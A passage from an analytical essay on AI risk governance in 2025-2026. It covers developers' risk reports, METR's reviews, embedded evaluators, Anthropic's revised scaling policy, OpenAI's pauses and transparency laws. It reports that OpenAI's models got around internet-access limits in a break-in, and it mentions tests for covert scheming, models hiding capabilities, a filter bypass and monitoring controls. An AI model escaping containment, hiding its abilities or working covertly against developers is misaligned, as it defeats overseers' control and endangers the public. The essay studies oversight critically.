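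Even a little favourable interpretation can matter. The imaginary test described earlier cleared 460 of every 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous, and flagged the other 540, 90 of them dangerous. Suppose the developer explains away 30% of the flags and reports those models as clear too. It then reports 622 models as clear, 37 of them dangerous, which raises the chance that a "clear" model is dangerous from about 2% to about 6%. Someone who considers the harm 20 times as bad as a delay should accept a clear result in the first case but not in the second.

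The flags a developer reports are as informative as before, because a company has little reason to invent them unless it wants to advertise how powerful its models are. People who distrust developers should therefore discount good news about safety much more heavily than bad news.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports document two cases of doubtful interpretation. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's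 own tests.

The second case concerned the threshold of doubled research progress. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in a private version that METR read. It gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

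In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence wasn't false, since it matched the company's central estimate, but it left out the doubt at the one point on the scale where it mattered. The public learned of the omission only because an outsider had read the nonpublic version.

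### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

A clear written commitment would make fair interpretation easier to check, because outsiders could compare a company's actions with its promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%.

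These scores measure what the companies wrote down, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. The raters checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgment. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since they published the scores in December 2025.

A company that copied the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. It would score 75% on governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision, but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, the area closest to testing. Companies could therefore fix much of their governance by borrowing from each other, but no company in the industry has written good evaluation commitments for the others to copy.

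The frameworks' wording makes it hard to hold companies to them. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and some measure their risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall together. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described anything like a dedicated executive for risk. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but it isn't clear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since vague commitments are harder to violate.

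Karnofsky argues that policies that look frustratingly vague can have a huge effect in the right setting. He may well be right, since a stated goal can get busy departments to cooperate, but it is mainly the company's own staff who can see whether this happens.

### How independent the evaluators are

Outside evaluators need to be independent enough to report what a company would rather not hear. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

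Some of the evidence of closeness between evaluators and developers comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has also disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the independence rules for accountants applied to it.

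Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence as holding no equity in the company being evaluated and not depending on it financially or operationally. The definition doesn't cover friendships. METR does fairly well on the financial part. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens.

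Operational dependence is harder to rule out. Of the fifteen model evaluations that METR lists on the same page, it did twelve in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR can also test a closed model after its release without the developer's help, but it can't test one before release unless the developer gives it access.

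Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to judge the relationship between developers and evaluators. METR (2026) sorts information about access, funding and its relations with AI companies into six levels of secrecy. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename. Evaluators probably could not get access without such rules, but the rules also mean that the public may not learn of an evaluation that ended without a report.

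METR's defenders can reply that very few people know how to evaluate a leading AI model, and most of them learned by working with or near the people who build such models. A rule that excluded everyone with friends at an AI company might leave nobody competent to do the work. They can argue that it is fairer to judge evaluators by particular decisions. METR has published two findings that a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish: that Anthropic's evidence didn't support its conclusion, and that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold the company said they hadn't.

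However, METR agreed in both reviews that the risk of catastrophe was low, so neither review shows what METR would do if it had to tell Anthropic that a valuable model was too dangerous to keep. METR's record is good evidence of candour, but it doesn't answer Gyges's complaint about authority. The public also can't judge evaluators by their decisions without seeing enough of the evidence, and that depends on the terms each company sets.

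### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about how a company monitors its own use of a model or responds to warning signs. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has been working to become an embedded evaluator, but the break-in supports the argument.

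Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the access of the six METR staff as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, 2026, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many of the terms.

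| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff, with company equipment and workspace | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they see | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's own risk team does | Model versions, code, data, monitoring systems and staff, as each agreed assessment requires |
| What they publish | Risk assessments, which Anthropic can't veto | Their own findings, though Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
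| What the company can remove | Sensitive information; METR can disclose that this happened and whether its findings depended on it | Confidential information; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |
| Timing | One major report appeared a week after the work ended | Apollo's team works inside OpenAI for four months |

Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish than METR.

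METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is an example of the first arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly half a year of one person's work, which partly supports the complaint about staffing.

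METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence on the grounds that other developers could use it to speed up. The concern is real, since a detailed account of how one company accelerated its research could show others how to do the same. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

Readers would need the redacted evidence to judge for themselves, because the published figures allow more than one reading. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index of model ability were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, but 1.4 times as fast when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It also said that much of the redacted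 evidence had several plausible interpretations. Redaction had been less of a problem earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and, apart from exceptions noted in the report, redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

A team of six from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings.

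OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from hearsay, but also gives the company some control over remarks staff would make only in private. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

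Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. An evaluator with a fixed assignment may be unable to follow a lead into another part of the company. But METR's team is too small to look everywhere at Anthropic even if it is allowed to, so the two arrangements could differ less in practice than their terms suggest.

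Goodfire's position is the oddest. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal reflects well on Goodfire's motives, but OpenAI's interest still raises doubts about Goodfire's independence, as it would if an accounting firm's client had recently tried to buy the firm.

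### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out that even when an evaluator has read a company's files and formed an informed opinion, other people still need a reason to believe it. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

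In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. Accountants can audit a company because it publishes accounts drawn up under set rules. AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that can be cleanly confirmed or refuted, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra, who was not writing on METR's behalf, wants the evidence itself to be public, because a field can't develop standards from private judgments. Anthropic's redactions show how hard it will be to make that evidence public. The four claims Apollo is testing at OpenAI are a step in the right direction, since each could turn out to be false.

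*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for a profession of AI auditors. Auditors would use non-public information to verify companies' claims about safety and security, and would examine the whole company rather than single models. An audit's conclusions would lapse when their assumptions stopped holding, for example after a major change to a model.

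The plan has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. At the second, which the plan recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors get more access and rely less on the company's word. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out important deception by the company. Current audits can therefore help someone who doubts a developer's competence or fairness, but they are much less useful to someone who thinks the developer would lie.

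Brundage and colleagues also propose rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard terms of engagement would keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the firms that audit American public companies.

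How to pay auditors remains a problem. An auditor who takes the company's money has a reason to please it, while one who refuses the money, as METR does, must find other funds to hire staff. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. A levy on developers that a public body paid out to auditors might give them both independence and enough staff. Contributors to Brundage and colleagues' plan include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would probably gain work from it, but also Casper, a prominent critic of the present system.

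### Why distrust leads people in opposite directions

Some people who distrust developers want the law to require outside evaluation, while others want to abandon evaluation altogether. The two groups may agree completely about the companies but disagree about whether the fault lies in the terms on which evaluators work or in evaluation itself.

If a company hides results or chooses friendly evaluators, a law can give evaluators a right of entry that the company can't withdraw, punish false statements, and take the choice of evaluator away from the company. That would answer Gyges's complaint about authority, though the company might still not act on the findings. But if nobody knows how to test for a danger, a legal mandate will only produce more bad tests with official approval. Someone who accepts Barnett and Thiergart's argument about models that hide their abilities has little reason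 to want such a mandate, however honest the evaluators are.

Alfour goes further and treats evaluators as part of the problem, because their reports make the companies look supervised. That risk is real, and greatest when people mistake evaluators' access for control. But events in 2026 are a reason to keep evaluators. Without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's statement that its research was "not yet" twice as fast, and no way of knowing how close that judgment was.

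Giving up on capability tests wouldn't remove the need for trust either. A government that limited training compute would still have to find out how much each company had used, and would probably have to send inspectors to check.

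## Whether test results change what developers do

Even a well-designed, honestly run test protects nobody if the developer carries on as planned. Companies have taken many precautions after worrying results, but they might have taken the same ones anyway to please their customers or lawyers, so it's unclear whether the tests made any difference.

### What counts as a binding constraint

A rule is a binding constraint only if the developer would have acted differently without it. Nobody can observe what the developer would have done, so any judgement about whether a rule is binding is an estimate.

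Whether a test changed a company's decision is a separate question from whether the company's policy did. Suppose a company tests a model, gets an alarming result and doesn't release the model to the public. The test changed the decision if the company would have released the model after a reassuring result. The policy changed it too if the company would have released the model without one, despite the alarming result. A cautious company may act on bad news even if no policy requires it.

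The effects of a test result range from mild to drastic. The main cases from 2025 and 2026 are:

| Effect | Case | Apparent trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards | Claude Opus 4, May 2025; Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Test results |
| Restricted access | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Test results |
| Delayed release | Anthropic's new advanced models, November 2026 | None declared |
| Halted or postponed training | OpenAI, August and September 2026 | Incidents |
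| Halted or postponed training | Anthropic, November 2026 | None declared |

The order reflects how much each step usually disrupts a business, but a mild step can still be expensive. If a model earns money at a steady rate, a filter that reduces sales by 1% for a year costs as much revenue as delaying the model's release by nearly four days.

No company in the table stopped training because a model crossed a capability threshold set in advance. This counts against the theory behind if-then commitments, but how much depends on what the companies gave up by taking each action and what they would have done anyway.

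### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards because its biological tests could no longer rule out danger. The company says it did so "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes how it still took considerable work, and cooperation between many departments, to make the model hard to jailbreak, or trick into giving forbidden help. Staff had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints about blocked questions, decide on requests for exemptions, and get the partners that serve Claude on other platforms to run the same filters.

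Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks as they are without something much like its policy. He says researchers prioritized jailbreak filters largely because of the policy, and busy people in other departments helped because the company had publicly declared the goal. He is hardly neutral, but direct testimony about what would have happened without such a policy is rare.

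Other companies have since fitted similar filters, so Anthropic could have done so anyway. Anthropic says its example spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way this can happen. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, some of the rivals' filters resulted from Anthropic's policy.

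The security half of ASL-3 is a weaker example. It led Anthropic to limit how much data can leave its network, to make the model weights, which are a huge file, harder to steal. But Karnofsky says people at the company disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against expert employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't, in which case he thinks Anthropic would probably have met the standard without the new controls. The policy did make the company expand its security staff faster, but he worries that it also drew attention away from duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

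In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, one researcher said they had found a way past the biological filters that took about 40 hours of work. The researcher's team reported the flaw, which has since been fixed.

The policy probably changed what Anthropic did, but only at the mildest level in the table, since the company still released the model.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

The policy would have faced a harder test at the next safety levels. According to a sentence PC Gamer quotes from the original policy, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models got ahead of its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

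Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026 and dropped the implied promise to pause alone. Most of the old map from capabilities to safeguards became a set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own obligations are now mainly to publish things:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress.
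- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe how dangerous the company's models are and what protects against the danger. They also have to admit any gap between Anthropic's protections and its recommendations for the industry.
- Outside experts must review the Risk Reports in some circumstances. Karnofsky says the requirement applies only at a very high level of capability, though Anthropic planned to start such reviews earlier.

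Under the new policy, Anthropic may go ahead with a model it considers high-risk. Karnofsky says the company would have to document its reasoning, compare its safeguards with its competitors', and describe what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: ambiguous test results, an unfavourable political climate, and requirements that no company could meet alone. The third is the most concrete. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached the next thresholds, perhaps within two years. In a report on securing model weights, the research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security as "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought the necessary protection could be reached in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so severely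 that the effect would be the same.

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the missing safeguards so loosely that it was sure to comply. It says it rejected this because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. It retreated publicly instead, which was at least more honest.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, is the version Cotra described as the latest in November. It has the same main parts as version 3.0 and, judging by its number, is the fourth revision in about four and a half months. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Anthropic therefore still uses capability thresholds, but crossing one no longer means it must stop on its own.

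### Whether a revisable policy was ever a commitment

Every version of the policy allowed Anthropic to change it. Habryka and Hubinger disagree about what that did to the promises inside it.

Habryka reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. They often said this when Habryka complained that Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, and they told Habryka to hold the company to the written thresholds instead. Habryka also cites an old exchange in which someone doubted that the policy specified when Anthropic would pause, and Hubinger insisted that it did.

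Hubinger replies that he had answered a question about the policy's text. The text did state the conditions for a pause, and whether Anthropic might later change them was a separate question. He adds that he had always said the policies would work mainly by turning into regulation. He now thinks that this is extremely unlikely and that people should put less weight on it. Version 3 relies on transparency instead.

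Habryka answers that someone who can drop a promise at any time has not committed to anything, and that the text didn't mention the condition that really mattered, which was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea when the time came. Habryka compares this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them all. The owner could truthfully say the old policy had been clear, but the users would still have a grievance.

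Karnofsky points out that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but he holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had promised to pause alone. Habryka replies that if the promise depended on what other companies did, Anthropic could have said so plainly in the policy. He exempts Karnofsky from this complaint because he has found Karnofsky's comments consistent over the years.

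Hubinger is right about what the text said. But the person he was answering seems to have wanted to know what Anthropic would do, and Habryka has the better argument on that question.

It doesn't follow that the policy was empty, because withdrawing a promise has a price. Karnofsky first pushed for the change in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. Anthropic also knew that some of its supporters would feel betrayed. A company that can rewrite its own rules will tend to behave like this:

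**it keeps a promise when the cost of keeping it < the cost of withdrawing it**

The ASL-3 safeguards were manageable, so Anthropic kept that promise. The next levels might have meant years without a new model, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to act on it. Strict conditions may be easiest to win while they apply only to future models, as Hubinger argued in 2023, but version 3 suggests that they are also easy to withdraw at that stage.

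Habryka had predicted the retreat. Drawing on an amateur's background in computer security, Habryka told people that no company developing AI at full speed could keep out state-backed hackers, and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. Habryka says nearly every Anthropic employee who heard this dismissed it.

Habryka also thinks the promise misled people outside the company. Some of them wanted America to build powerful AI before China did. When Habryka objected that China would steal the weights, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing that. If they planned around a level of security that was never achievable, the promise did harm even though Anthropic never formally broke it.

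Habryka concludes that "If-then commitments are dead" and that people working on AI safety should campaign for immediate limits instead. One participant who had previously disagreed with Habryka about such policies said, "your perspective on RSPs aged better than mine", but still rejected parts of the argument. Habryka's conclusion fits promises to stop, but it goes too far as a general claim because Anthropic carried out its if-then commitment on ASL-3 safeguards.

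### Achievable goals and rigid ones

Karnofsky does not regret the change. He thinks a company reduces risk most when its goals are ambitious but within reach. He compares this to a five-kilometre race, which he would finish faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

The ASL-3 goals gave many departments at Anthropic something definite to finish. Preparation for the next level, ASL-4, lacked that urgency. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed and would probably waste a lot of effort, or make small improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Karnofsky also doubts that the threat of a halt to training had motivated people. He thinks they worked because they knew the company's leaders had publicly backed a goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. Managers can create that pressure without promising to stop training, for instance through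 performance reviews.

Rigid promises also have drawbacks that outsiders may not see. Staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may follow its wording and ignore its purpose. A requirement that turns out to be the wrong one takes people away from better work. One that uses a lot of resources for a small gain in safety can turn colleagues against safety measures in general.

There is a little evidence that companies meet safety goals even when there is no penalty for missing them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal system for finding ways past its biological and chemical filters. The system had to do this at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of finishing by January 1, 2027, but reported that it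 had finished on October 6, 2026. This is only one goal, and Anthropic both chose it and judged the result, so it could have chosen a goal it was likely to achieve.

Karnofsky admits that nobody yet knows whether the Roadmap will drive as much work as the old commitments did, and that nothing in the policy ensures the Roadmap or the Risk Reports will be good. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' reports and that companies with weaker ones will feel pressure to improve, which assumes that enough people read the reports.

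Critics who prefer rigid goals often disagree with Karnofsky about how safety improves with effort. He thinks each added safeguard reduces the risk somewhat, and rejects the view that disaster is almost certain unless companies do dramatically better. If securing a model's weights takes ten measures, and each stops a tenth of the likely thieves, a company that completes five has halved the danger. But a skilled spy agency may need only one gap, so nine measures might protect against it little better than none. Against such a threat, a goal the company can reach may leave the danger almost unchanged. Someone who thinks the worst risks from AI are of this kind will want goals based on what safety requires, even if that means stopping.

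### Restricting Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after dropping its implied promise to hold back dangerous models on its own. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It announced a model of the same class for general use on June 9, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

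The test results very probably changed this decision, since Anthropic had normally sold its best models to anyone who would pay. As a result, the general public had no model of this class for about two months. Anthropic also committed usage credits to the search for flaws. Fortune (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, though Mythos Preview may not have been the only reason.

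The policy is much less likely to have caused Anthropic to restrict the model, since the company was no longer bound by any promise to pause. The restriction therefore supports Karnofsky's claim that a company with committed staff will do sensible things without being bound to do them. It offers less reassurance about companies whose staff care less. A sceptic could add that withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is excellent publicity, and that the restriction ended as soon as Anthropic had a version it was willing to sell widely.

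The results also changed what Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked of governments. He wrote in June that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly sought measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips because little else seemed possible. He now thought these were not enough, and cited Mythos Preview as perhaps the clearest evidence of AI's power and risks. Anthropic had hoped in 2023 that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade others. Mythos Preview seems to have provided more persuasive evidence than the ambiguous biological tests did.

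### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI went further than restricting a model by twice pausing some of its work after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access in that incident. On August 18, the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the second pause came after a research model had gained limited internet access.

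An incident caused the September pause. The August pause began about a month after the break-in, when OpenAI was also promising new safety rules, so an incident is a much more likely cause than a test score. Neither pause seems to have happened because a model reached a capability threshold and a policy required a halt.

The two pauses together lasted about three and a half weeks, although the first covered only some of the training. That is a real setback for a company whose rivals are close behind. But OpenAI would probably have had to stop for a while with or without a policy, because a laboratory that has just lost control of an experiment can't sensibly repeat it before fixing the containment.

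The break-in happened during an evaluation, so defenders can say that testing exposed the problem. But the test was not designed to measure that problem, which came to light only after another company had suffered the break-in.

OpenAI has since adopted if-then rules triggered by what a model is doing at the moment, rather than by a measurement of what it might be able to do. Fortune describes monitoring tools meant to alert the company's safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, with an automatic pause if the alert cannot be resolved in that time. OpenAI says a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These rules may be easier to keep, because halting one job for an afternoon costs far less than halting a company for a year, but they don't protect against dangers the monitors don't recognise.

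### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused general releases of new advanced models.

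What triggered the delay is unclear. Amodei called the delay proactive and said that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had caused it. But Anthropic had recently met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, according to a securities filing of November 10 quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. According to the report on Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic did not think that model had met the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

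The delay came less than three weeks after the filing, and better security and alignment are sensible responses to such a finding. The threshold may well have contributed to the delay. If so, Anthropic did roughly what the old policy would have suggested, but voluntarily and on a much smaller scale.

Another test result may have contributed to the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours that weekend of an AI breakthrough in defeating encryption, which some experts dismissed as overblown. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The finding and the delay may be unrelated, but Amodei's denial of a security incident does not rule out a connection, because a worrying discovery in a test is not a security incident.

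Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In METR's November figures, the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow by about 30% for a rival's models during a six-week delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Even so, its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors apparently didn't think the delay would ruin the company.

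It also isn't clear how long the delay will last. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying it could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic makes that decision itself, so it can extend the delay if the work goes badly, but nothing stops it from accepting too little progress.

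In the same essay, Amodei calls for a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days. That may be enough to test whether the idea is workable, but the shorter period probably also reflects how long Anthropic thinks it can wait on its own while its competitors keep going.

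Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act in ways that aren't obvious from outside. The delay fits the first description better than most of Anthropic's decisions do. It still doesn't make the policy a binding constraint, because Karnofsky, who wrote much of the policy, doesn't believe any leading company will slow down significantly on the basis of one.

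### How companies respond to outside findings

All these cases are famous, and most involve a company's own tests or accidents. Outside evaluators produce many more findings, which get less attention. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to trace what happened to these findings. They collected reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026.

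| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about leading models, from 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific, proportionate, publicly documented company response | 154 of 179 (86%) |
| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 of 211 (19%) |
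| Cases of policy uptake that involved binding action | 1 |

The researchers used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard, so companies can't easily dismiss the 211 findings as other people's concerns. The study's most striking result is that only one case was binding. On the public record, outside evaluation has so far informed policy much more often than it has compelled anyone to act.

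The 86% figure needs more care because a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, counted as a response only if the company publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Companies have ordinary reasons not to publish or explain a fix. Describing a repaired flaw may help attackers find a similar one. A company may also have discovered the problem itself before the outside report came out, or fixed it in its next model without mentioning why. The fix to Anthropic's biological filters that the researcher described would count only if Anthropic had published it and credited the finding.

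But silent repairs would have to be common to change the overall result. The study found adequate public responses to 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings. To have dealt with even half of the 179, companies would need to have quietly fixed at least 65 of the other 154, or about two in five. That is possible, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

The count could also overstate how much findings change what companies do, because a developer may credit an evaluator for a safeguard it had already planned. And the study covers only third-party findings, so it would not include Anthropic's decision to adopt the Opus 4 safeguards after its own tests. A company could ignore outsiders' findings while taking its own seriously.

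Casper has long argued for evaluations with legal consequences, and the study's recommendations are consistent with that view. The study compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and calls for formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. If developers had to answer every serious finding in writing, even if only to explain why they disagreed, outsiders could begin to tell whether a problem had been quietly fixed or neglected. That is a reason to require a formal response even if companies don't ignore what evaluators tell them.

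## Which alternatives are politically feasible

A duty to respond to evaluators' serious findings would require a law, as would nearly every measure that critics prefer to testing. Defenders of testing often reply that nothing better is feasible. A feasible measure is one that legislators will enact and officials can enforce, but it must also reduce the risk to be worth having. A county can ban data centers within weeks and enforce the ban with a building inspector, but the developer may build in the next county. A worldwide limit on AI training might reduce the risk much more, but no government has come close to enacting one.

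A rough way to compare such measures is to multiply:

**expected benefit = chance of enactment × share enforced × risk reduction where enforced**

People who agree about every measure's effects can still disagree about which to pursue, because they disagree about how far political will can change. Suppose a disclosure law has an 80% chance of passing, officials can enforce 90% of it, and it would cut the risk by 3% if fully enforced. Its expected reduction in risk is about 2.2%. A strict cap on training with a 5% chance of passing, 70% enforcement and a 60% cut in risk if fully enforced has almost the same expected reduction, 2.1%. If campaigners could raise the cap's chance of passing to 10%, its expected reduction would be nearly twice the disclosure law's.

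### The laws that have passed

Licensing looked likely in 2023, when OpenAI advocated it for powerful models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the politics then changed and a consensus began to form around a milder approach, in which developers write and publish safety frameworks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the model for a politically feasible alternative. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a response to the dilemma that regulating early may entrench bad rules while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the means to check what the companies report. California still has to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. New York, with its RAISE Act, and Illinois have followed.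 According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

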